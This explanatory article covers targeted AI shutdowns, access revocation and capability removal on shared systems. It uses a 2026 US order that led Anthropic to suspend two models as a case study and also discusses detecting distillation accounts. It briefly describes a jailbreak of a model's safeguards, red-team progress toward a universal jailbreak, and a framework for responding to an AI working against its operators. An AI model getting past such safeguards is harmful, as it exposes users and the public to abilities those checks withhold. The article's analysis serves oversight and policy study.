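# Targeted AI shutdown, access revocation and capability removal on shared systems

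## What does it mean to aim an AI shutdown at one party?

A targeted AI shutdown is an attempt to stop one party, or one kind of use, while the same AI system keeps working for everyone else. The party might be a fraud ring, a company under sanctions, a foreign military or a customer who broke the terms of service. Governments and AI developers both attempt this, and both find it difficult because people share AI systems. One model on one company's servers may serve a hospital, a bank and a fraudster at the same time, and cutting off the fraudster may cut off the other two as well. Similarly, a US order against foreign users in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*.

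How finely anyone can aim depends first on where the switch sits.

### Who holds which switch

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, often many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and keep running it without anyone's permission. Many leading developers therefore keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request and receives the model's answer, while the weights stay on those servers.

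Here the developer has nearly all the control. It can refuse a single request, close an account, change the model behind the interface or take the model down. Every other customer shares that model, and so do the people who use those customers' products, often without knowing which model they are using. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that a developer can identify paying customers more easily than these second-order users. To single out one second-order user, the developer may need identity checks and data from the company that provides the product.

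A cloud reseller offers another developer's model to its own customers. Some resellers only pass requests on to the developer's API, while others hold a copy of the weights and run the model themselves. A customer banned from the developer's own service is not automatically banned from the reseller's, and the developer cannot shut the model down alone if a reseller holds the weights. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require such resellers to comply with their decisions.

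Cloud companies can target a shutdown less precisely than developers can. Most large AI deployments run on clusters that belong to cloud companies, which may be able to remove a tenant's model from use altogether, but only the developer can restrict particular features. Removing the model leaves the cloud company's other tenants unaffected but cuts off all of that tenant's users. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise has the AI company revoke or restrict access to the model in an emergency, while the compute provider suspends the hardware.

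A developer cannot shut off a model with open weights, which anyone can download. It can take down the download page, but existing copies keep running and their holders can pass them on. Researchers, start-ups and the target all hold identical files. If the target rents its computing power, the provider can still cut off its access. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to shutting down the servers of websites that sell illegal drugs, whose operators often stay anonymous. No provider can do this if the target owns its machines.

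An open standard offers even less to switch off. It is a published technical specification that anyone may implement, such as a protocol that links models to outside tools, and it works without a central machine. Its maintainers can revise the text, but they cannot take away what people already know from reading it, and a revision that locks out one implementer may break compatibility for the rest.

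AI agents, which act through software tools as well as produce text, add another place to intervene. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends the email. Someone who controls that program or account can revoke a password or cut a connection to halt the agent, whatever the model produces, without affecting the model's other users. But several companies may control the parts of one agent, and a stop at one point can leave the activity running at another.

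### Stopping the system, the party or the ability

People use "shutdown" loosely for three different interventions. A shutdown in the strict sense stops the system for everyone. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta shut down its model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases but note that neither model had been out long enough for others to build much on it, so these early shutdowns are poor evidence of the harm a shutdown causes once a model is built into other people's products.

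Access revocation stops a party from using a system without changing the system itself. OpenAI has blocked individual internet addresses and, on one occasion, the whole of Italy. Blocking Italy was still access revocation, although the target was very broad, a country of some sixty million people.

Capability removal changes the model so that it can no longer do a given thing for anyone. If a developer retrains a model to stop it from designing pathogens, a vaccine researcher loses its help along with a weapon-maker who asks the same question. Retraining may not actually remove the ability, though. O'Brien and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that uses people's ratings to steer the model's answers, moves a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability.

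Chinese law includes both of the first two interventions. According to Perez, the country's 2023 measures on generative AI allow a provider to limit or end service to a user who uses it unlawfully, and allow regulators to suspend the whole service if the provider refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious. Perez finds binding stop requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments. He excludes measures against a single user because they "leave the system running for everyone else". That exclusion suits his question of whether anyone can halt a dangerous system, but it doesn't suit the study of targeted shutdowns, which are meant to keep the system running for everyone else.

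Other classifications group these actions differently. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a taxonomy based on real incidents, puts removing a feature in the same category as withdrawing a whole service, and puts limits on use in particular contexts or regions in a separate one. This is a reasonable way to record what companies do after an incident, but it obscures who is affected, since a customer may not notice a missing feature but will notice a missing model.

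### Two ways to miss

An intervention can miss its target in two ways. Leakage is the share of the target's use that continues despite the intervention. Spillover is the intervention's effect on parties or uses that were not the target.

An invented service has 100 equally active users, 5 of whom are targets. The provider bans 14 accounts, 4 belonging to targets and 10 to other people. One of the 5 targets keeps using the service, so leakage is 20%. Ten of the 95 other users lose access, so spillover is about 11%. Spillover is easy to confuse with the share of banned accounts that belonged to the wrong people, which is 10 of 14, or 71%. The provider could truthfully report that the ban spared 89% of ordinary users, even though most of the people it banned were not targets.

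Suppose the provider gives each account a suspicion score and bans every account above some threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add accounts to the ban, so leakage falls or stays the same, and spillover rises or stays the same.

| Ban | Targets hit (of 5) | Others hit (of 95) | Leakage | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Narrow | 2 | 1 | 60% | 1% |
| As in the example | 4 | 10 | 20% | 11% |
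| Wide | 5 | 40 | 0% | 42% |
| Shutdown for all | 5 | 95 | 0% | 100% |

If the provider keeps widening the action, it ends in a full shutdown. The provider can lower both errors at once only by telling targets from other users more accurately. For instance, identity checks could let it catch the same 4 targets while hitting 2 bystanders instead of 10.

In real cases, the simple count can be too high or too low. If the one remaining target had been sending half of all the targets' requests, leakage measured by use would be 50% rather than 20%. If one of the ten wrongly banned accounts belonged to a company whose product serves two thousand people, most of the harm would fall on people who aren't on the provider's list of users. A banned customer may also open a new account or move to a competitor, so leakage may be far lower in the first hour than a month later.

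The rarer the targets are among users, the more people are also wrongly cut off for each target stopped. At the same error rates, a service with a million users and the same 5 targets would wrongly cut off about 105,000 people to stop 4 of the targets.

Internet engineers have faced the problem of blocking one party without affecting others for decades. Barnes (2016), in *Blocking and Filtering Considerations*, a document of the Internet Architecture Board, traces unwanted traffic back to the Morris worm, a program that infected many networked computers in 1988, and describes how methods of restricting such traffic developed alongside the network. Engineers call it overblocking when a block also affects traffic it wasn't aimed at. i2Coalition's *DNS at Risk* (2025) attributes overblocking and collateral damage to imprecise orders to block addresses and domain names, though i2Coalition has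 a stake in the matter because it represents an industry that has to carry out such orders. A CircleID commentary (2016) on the Architecture Board's advice says that a local block can disturb traffic around the world, and that blocking as close as possible to the edge of the network limits the wider effect. The equivalent in AI would be to close the target's account before interfering with the shared model.

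### The 2023 list of measures

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to have a plan for models that turn out to be catastrophically dangerous after release, which is a different problem from acting against a single target. They called the available responses deployment corrections. They included selective responses because customers come to depend on a model, so a developer that can only shut everything down will hesitate, while one with more selective tools can more easily act early. Their list has five categories and draws heavily on an earlier appendix by Shevlane and colleagues on safety controls for released models. The right-hand column below is inferred from their descriptions and does not appear in their table.

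| Category | What it includes | Selective by |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocklists and allowlists of people or groups | User |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on the model's calls to other software, on end users or on applications | Neither, unless caps differ between users |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filters, removal of dangerous abilities, shorter memory for earlier text, limits on retraining or autonomy | Use, for filters and removed abilities; mostly neither for the rest |
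| Use case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications, narrower versions of the model, limits on tools | Use |
| Shutdown | Withdrawal from the market, cutting power, destroying the model, a ban on re-release until an independent review | Neither |

The categories in the column overlap. A rule against using a model in, say, self-driving cars selects by use, but the developer enforces it by finding and penalizing the users who break it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say that such a rule requires "Know-Your-Customer" procedures, the identity checks that banks use. A cap on prompts per hour applies regardless of who sends them or why, but it restricts only heavy users, so it may work fairly well against a target that runs thousands of automated agents.

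Within the first category, the most important choice is whether access is granted or refused by default. A blocklist refuses access to the parties it names and admits everyone else, so leakage occurs when the provider fails to identify a target. An allowlist admits only the parties it names, so spillover occurs when the provider has not vetted an innocent user. The provider must also draw up an allowlist before an emergency if it is to spare anyone.

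A hypothetical case in the paper shows how the measures combine. Company A raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then find political operatives using such agents to destabilize a small country's government, and a second network of agents turns out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. Nobody knows who is directing the second network, so the company cannot blocklist them. Instead, it restores the old hourly limit for everyone except safety-critical customers already on an allowlist, such as emergency services and energy firms. It also contacts other safety-critical customers to arrange fallbacks. Identifying the culprits and lifting the limit takes several months. Until then, ordinary customers are restricted because of someone else's misuse, but they keep access to the model, which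 they would have lost in a shutdown.

An allowlist can control which features each user gets as well as who gets access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting outside auditors retrain a model and use it in full, while other customers get a narrower version they can't retrain. This arrangement restricts access by both user and use. It relies on the accounts being secure, and in another of the paper's scenarios the company abandons its allowlist because it fears attackers would hijack the accounts on it.

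The framework works only if the developer, or another party upstream, still controls access. According to the paper's abstract, the framework covers models behind an interface, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models such as BLOOM or Llama-2. Theft or a leak of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. This seriously limits the framework against a capable adversary, since a party that expects a ban has a strong reason to obtain the weights beforehand.

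Later work has mostly kept the five categories. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which refers to the 2023 paper as "our report", restates them unchanged as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also repeats them, but criticizes the original for treating the matter as one of corporate procedure and leaving the engineering open. It calls for ways to limit disruption to downstream services during a shutdown. It also describes a harm that the five categories do not reflect, which is that researchers who need a stable model to reproduce earlier results lose it when a developer alters or withdraws it. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) adds that withdrawing one style of access can be hard to carry out and can hurt particular groups of users, even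 if the model stays up.

The clearest departure is Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which sorts responses by the severity of the incident and by whether the AI system is working against its operators. When it is, the mildest class of response includes "targeted isolation". The next includes shutting down networks and denying computing power, and the most severe extends to power grids, with catastrophic collateral damage accepted to prevent something worse. In the terms used here, Gruetzemacher tolerates more spillover as leakage becomes more dangerous. That approach suits a runaway system better than a banned customer, because cutting off a customer seldom justifies a blackout.

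## What happened when the United States barred foreign users from two AI models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which companies and agencies use its models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

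### From release to shutdown

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get past its safeguards with specially written prompts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on June 11, according to Digital Today's summary of reporting by Politico. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* describes how senior officials then spent about 24 hours on the problem. In several calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them that the flaw was limited and that nobody had broken the safeguards as a whole.

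According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". If the source is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before any written order arrived. Some later accounts say the 90-minute deadline applied to the ban on foreign users, as a member of the House of Lords did in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The difference matters for judging what the government wanted, because the call was about withdrawing the models altogether.

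The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, which the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical equivalent of a global kill switch.

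### Why an order against some users stopped all of them

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for the full suspension: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but the order applied by nationality. It covered a French engineer working in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic's customers would also have had to check the nationality of their own staff and users.

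Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all of them vetted, and in principle Anthropic could have kept it running for the American organizations among them. But Anthropic had vetted organizations rather than individual employees, and large American companies employ many foreigners. The order also encouraged caution, because Anthropic could be prosecuted for giving a foreigner access but faced no penalty for cutting off an American.

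With a few weeks' notice, the company might have drawn up an allowlist of verified Americans. This would have reduced spillover, though some foreign users would probably still have got in. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told The Economist that hackers can buy American identities on the black market. According to the same article, which Hindustan Times republished, Chinese users get into Claude fairly easily even though Anthropic bars them.

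More notice would not have solved the problem of Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein points out that a ban covering foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, also speaking to The Economist, thought the approach could not last long because American AI companies employ so many foreigners that such a ban would in effect end their research.

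### Who lost access

All other Anthropic models remained available, including Opus 4.8, which already answered requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Most customers therefore had an obvious fallback.

Americans as well as foreigners lost access to both models. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which must mean those who could have used it, since it had been out for three days. Mythos was available to far fewer. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access through Glasswing earlier in June. The US government may have kept its access. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (Irish Times, 2026) cites officials and executives who said that the Pentagon and other agencies were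 still using Anthropic's most advanced models, though they may have meant earlier ones.

Allied governments and companies had the most to lose, because many had spent months negotiating for access. Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order made no exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, US partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

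Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, very probably lost access too. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* reports that the institute was "locked out". On June 16 a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested both models before release, and that they were now unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* identifies her as Baroness Lloyd of Effra. She did not say whether the institute had kept any separate access, so The Economist is the only direct source for the claim that it was locked out.

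The damage from the shutdown is harder to assess. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and found their tools disabled without warning. But few institutions can have come to rely heavily on a model in three days, so the episode, like those of Tay and Galactica, is a poor guide to the harm of withdrawing an established model. The loss of Mythos was probably more serious for cybersecurity defenders, some of whom had used an earlier version since April. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter saying that the ban hampered efforts to find and patch flaws.

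### The staged return

Anthropic began negotiating with Commerce Department officials in Washington on Monday, June 15. The British government had lobbied for an exemption over the weekend, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reports.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list at any time. The list contained over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), and Chatham House notes that all of the organizations were American.

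Anthropic could actually apply this second rule. It no longer had to know each user's nationality, only whether the user belonged to a listed organization, and it already managed access to Mythos by organization. A Canadian at a listed American company could use the model again, but a Canadian company could not.

On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Lutnick's letter also recorded commitments by the company, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists from a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce can bring back the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic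 fails to keep these commitments, according to the Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. People who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait until Anthropic re-enabled it there.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | General public | Vetted Glasswing partners |
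| June 12 to 26 | Suspended for all users | Suspended for all users |
| June 26 to 30 | Suspended for all users | Over 100 listed US organizations, including their foreign staff |
| From July 1 | General public again | Listed US organizations, with other partners to follow |

Foreign partners waited longest for Mythos 5, and they do not seem to have all regained access on a single date. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the remaining Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign, although it no longer needed a license to serve them. In a note added the next day, the company reported that access to both models had been restored, but it did not mention those partners. On July 2, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) still described the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models.

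The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The June order may not explain all of that delay, since the EU had needed weeks of negotiation to get its original offer. Britain's AI Security Institute published findings on Mythos 5 during the summer, which suggests that it had regained access by then. But Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, which launched on September 1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No export control was in force by then, and the company's reasons are unknown.

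### The dispute over the trigger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gave the government's side on X. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks presented the export control as a reluctant last resort and said the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Other officials told Politico that they had first asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily.

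In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

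These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that officials wanted the models withdrawn and that Anthropic did not withdraw them when first asked. It is less clear that Amodei refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic needed until the end of June to build and test its new classifier, so it could have met a demand to fix or remove the model within 90 minutes only by removing it. The Anthropic source could also be right that the company had no earlier warning of a national security threat, if officials had discussed the jailbreak in the previous day's calls without calling it one.

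Anthropic later tested whether the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. Several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic did not mention in its first statement. All eight other models Anthropic lists for this test could produce the same demonstration, including the small and relatively cheap Haiku 4.5. If the result is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners, since Kimi K2.7 was freely available to them.

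Anthropic ran this test and had an interest in the outcome. The test also covers only the results in Amazon's report, and the same technique might have produced something worse on different code. Anthropic responds that it had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests so that a user could get slightly past them without reaching anything dangerous.

The company's view has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, an authority on software vulnerabilities who reviewed Amazon's paper, told The Economist that the techniques mainly helped defenders. According to the legal scholar Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the paper misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

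Officials still had reasons to worry about Fable 5. On the day of its release, the head of the British institute's red team, which attacks models to test them, reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to The Stack. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from the abilities of Mythos. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Anthropic has the stronger argument about what Amazon found. The government's fear is easier to defend if it concerns future jailbreaks, though Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal one.

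### A switch aimed at allies?

Many European politicians took the order as proof that Washington could and would cut them off. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe called it a "kill switch", and leaders from the far right to the far left demanded AI systems under European control. The order's wording gave them grounds, since it sorted people by nationality and exempted no ally. Christakis rejects the idea of a switch aimed at Europe but makes the same criticism of the order's scope, which cut off a French or British specialist defending critical infrastructure while leaving an American cybercriminal unaffected.

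Christakis argues that the foreign-person rule was a by-product of the law officials used. By most accounts, they first wanted the models withdrawn for all users, including Americans. When Anthropic declined, officials needed a power they could use the same day. The only one clearly available was export control, which governs transfers to foreigners and gives no obvious authority over Americans' use at home. Anthropic then suspended the models for everyone, as officials had originally asked, and they seemed content with that.

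The first step of this argument has good support, because sources on opposing sides describe the demand in similar terms. Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, also reports that officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. The last step is weaker. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. If it could have, the order would have cut off America's allies while Americans kept their access, as the European critics feared.

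The refusal to exempt Britain makes sense without hostility to allies if the worry was a hole in the safeguards, since the hole would have been just as open to anyone using a British account. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 country would be "completely illogical", in a story that Awesome Capital reposted in *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). A deliberate move against allies would also have undercut the administration's program to promote American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order showed decision makers no longer cared about that program's strategy.

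The targeting of foreign users was at least partly deliberate, however. Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an official also linked the length of the restriction to the time needed to harden the government's national security apparatus. These are reasons to keep the models from China or Russia, but the order applied equally to Canada.

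The Economist suggests that the June order was instead aimed at Anthropic itself. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order on X. Officials denied any connection. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Anthropic, however, faced an order backed by criminal penalties. The dispute may explain that difference, but so may Anthropic's refusal to withdraw its models when officials first asked.

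Christakis's reading is the best explanation of the June 12 order, but it explains the June 26 list less well. By then officials were no longer bound to a rule about nationality and could choose by name who got Mythos 5 back. They allowed American companies' foreign employees to use the model, so they did not object to foreigners as such. Yet they put no allied company or agency on the list. Vetting American organizations first may have been quicker, but allies still had a stronger complaint about the list than about the original order.

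## How can a provider cut off one customer, and how often does it hit the wrong one?

A provider can close an account in seconds, but first it has to know whose account it is. In June 2026 Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality quickly enough to apply an order about foreigners. A provider trying to cut off one known company has a similar problem, because the company may use other people's names, cards and internet connections.

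### What a provider can know about a user

Providers work out who a user is from six main kinds of evidence. The times below are rough estimates.

| Signal | What it proves | Time to check | Whom it confuses with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Someone controls this email address, phone number or card | Seconds | Relatives, colleagues and clients who share a card |
| Network address | The request came through this connection | Instant | Everyone else on the connection |
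| Location | The connection appears to be in this country | Instant | Travelers, foreign residents and people whose traffic passes through another country |
| Identity documents | Someone presented a document with this name and nationality | Minutes, or days if a person reviews it | People with the same name, and victims of identity theft |
| Corporate ownership | Who legally controls the customer | Minutes for a listed company, weeks for a complicated private group | Subsidiaries that have nothing to do with the parent's conduct |
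| Patterns of use | What the account does | Hours to weeks | Researchers, software testers and other heavy users |

Payment records rarely reveal who opened an account with a stolen card. They are more useful for linking accounts. If forty accounts use the same card, the provider can treat them as one customer, but an accounting firm that pays for forty clients would produce the same record.

Users can easily fake their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server somewhere else. A user in a barred country can appear to be in Frankfurt, for example. A provider can refuse connections from known VPN servers, but that would also block staff at the many companies that require a VPN.

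An identity document is stronger evidence, but only about the person who opened the account. The owner may lend or sell the account afterward. On a company account, the document may belong to one administrator while hundreds of employees send the requests.

### Banning by ownership

Anthropic's terms already barred use in certain regions, including China, but the company found that firms from those regions were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any organization under the control of a barred jurisdiction, wherever it operates, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in barred regions. The company argues that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.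 According to Outlook Business's *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, the rule also applies to customers who use Claude through other companies' clouds.

Indirect ownership is hard to measure because multiplying stakes and tracing control can give different answers. For example, if a company in Shanghai holds 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which holds 60% of a software firm in Germany, multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of the German firm, less than half. But the Shanghai company controls the German firm, because it can outvote the other owners of the Singapore company, which can outvote the other owners of the German firm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method, though its emphasis on control suggests that Anthropic would count the German firm as barred.

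Ownership is a poor indicator of what a customer does with a model. The German firm would lose access even if it made accounting software and never sent anything to its parent. A firm that is 49% owned by Chinese companies might keep its access while working closely with them. Anthropic bears some of the cost of such a broad rule. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would affect revenue.

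The rule decides who may hold an account. Anthropic still has to discover when a barred company holds one under another name.

### Finding the accounts behind a false name

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were collecting answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to distill Claude.

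Individual requests revealed little. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider therefore has to let much of this traffic through before it can recognize the pattern.

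Anthropic then combined several signals to identify the labs. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced request metadata to specific researchers at the lab. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

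Of the three campaigns, MiniMax's accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot's for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek's for more than 150,000. If Anthropic had stopped only MiniMax, two of the three labs would have continued, so leakage would have been 67% counted by lab but about 21% counted by exchange.

Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it describes its evidence without publishing the underlying records. None of the labs had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The claim about DeepSeek has some support, since OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but it doesn't say how many innocent accounts its detection tools flagged.

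People whose work resembles distillation are the most likely to be flagged. DeepSeek, for instance, had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a university group comparing AI models might do the same thousands of times a day. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often. As a result, honest students and new companies face closer checks, and they often have few records to prove who they are.

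### Everyone behind one network address

Anthropic also compared the network addresses that requests came from. An address can help link accounts, but blocking one may cut off many people who share it. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, gives the example of an apartment building whose residents all reach a site through one address belonging to their internet provider.

This happens because IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unused ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers responded with carrier-grade network address translation, which puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single public address. Unlike people who choose a VPN, these subscribers usually don't know they are sharing. If a provider blocks an address to stop one of a thousand subscribers,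 it also cuts off the other 999, and the target can return through another connection.

In *One IP address, many users* (2025), Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed measured how websites treat users who share an IP address. They trained a classifier to recognize shared addresses from their traffic, using more than 200,000 addresses that internet providers shared among subscribers, 180,000 that belonged to VPNs and similar services, and nearly 900,000 ordinary ones. The classifier sorted 98% of test addresses correctly.

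Researchers found that websites limited the rate of requests from subscribers' shared addresses three times as often as from other addresses. Automated traffic doesn't explain the difference, because on average 7% of requests from a shared address appeared to come from bots, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. The medians were almost equal, at 4.8% and 4.7%. The averages differed because a minority of unshared addresses sent almost nothing but automated requests.

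Part of the difference probably arises because a thousand people sharing an address send more requests than one household, so they reach a fixed per-address limit sooner even if each of them behaves normally. The threefold figure also counts addresses rather than people, so it understates the difference in the number of people affected.

Internet providers in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia rely heavily on shared addresses, and African addresses have the most users behind each one. An AI company that blocked addresses without checking for sharing would therefore tend to cut off more bystanders in poorer countries. The study covers websites in general, and rate limits slow users down without banning them, so its figures don't estimate wrongful bans by AI companies. The same remedy would still work for these companies, which could allow more requests from an address they know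 is shared or act against a single account behind it.

### Why an accurate test can ban mostly innocent people

Even a very accurate test makes many mistakes when targets are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to targets. Its test catches 99% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

The test catches 990 of the 1,000 target accounts, so leakage is 1%. It also flags 9,999 of the other 9,999,000 accounts, so spillover is 0.1%. If the provider bans all 10,989 flagged accounts, 91% of the bans hit the wrong accounts, even though both error rates are low.

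Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate is the share of targets among all accounts, and here there is one target for every 9,999 other accounts. The test flags 99% of targets and 0.1% of other accounts, so a target is 990 times as likely to be flagged. A flag therefore raises the odds that an account is a target from 1:9,999 to 990:9,999, or about 1:10. The provider needs either much stronger evidence or a group in which targets are more common.

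| Variation on the example | Target accounts caught | Other accounts banned | Share of bans that are correct | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test as described | 990 of 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% | 1% |
| It wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 | 990 of 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 1% |
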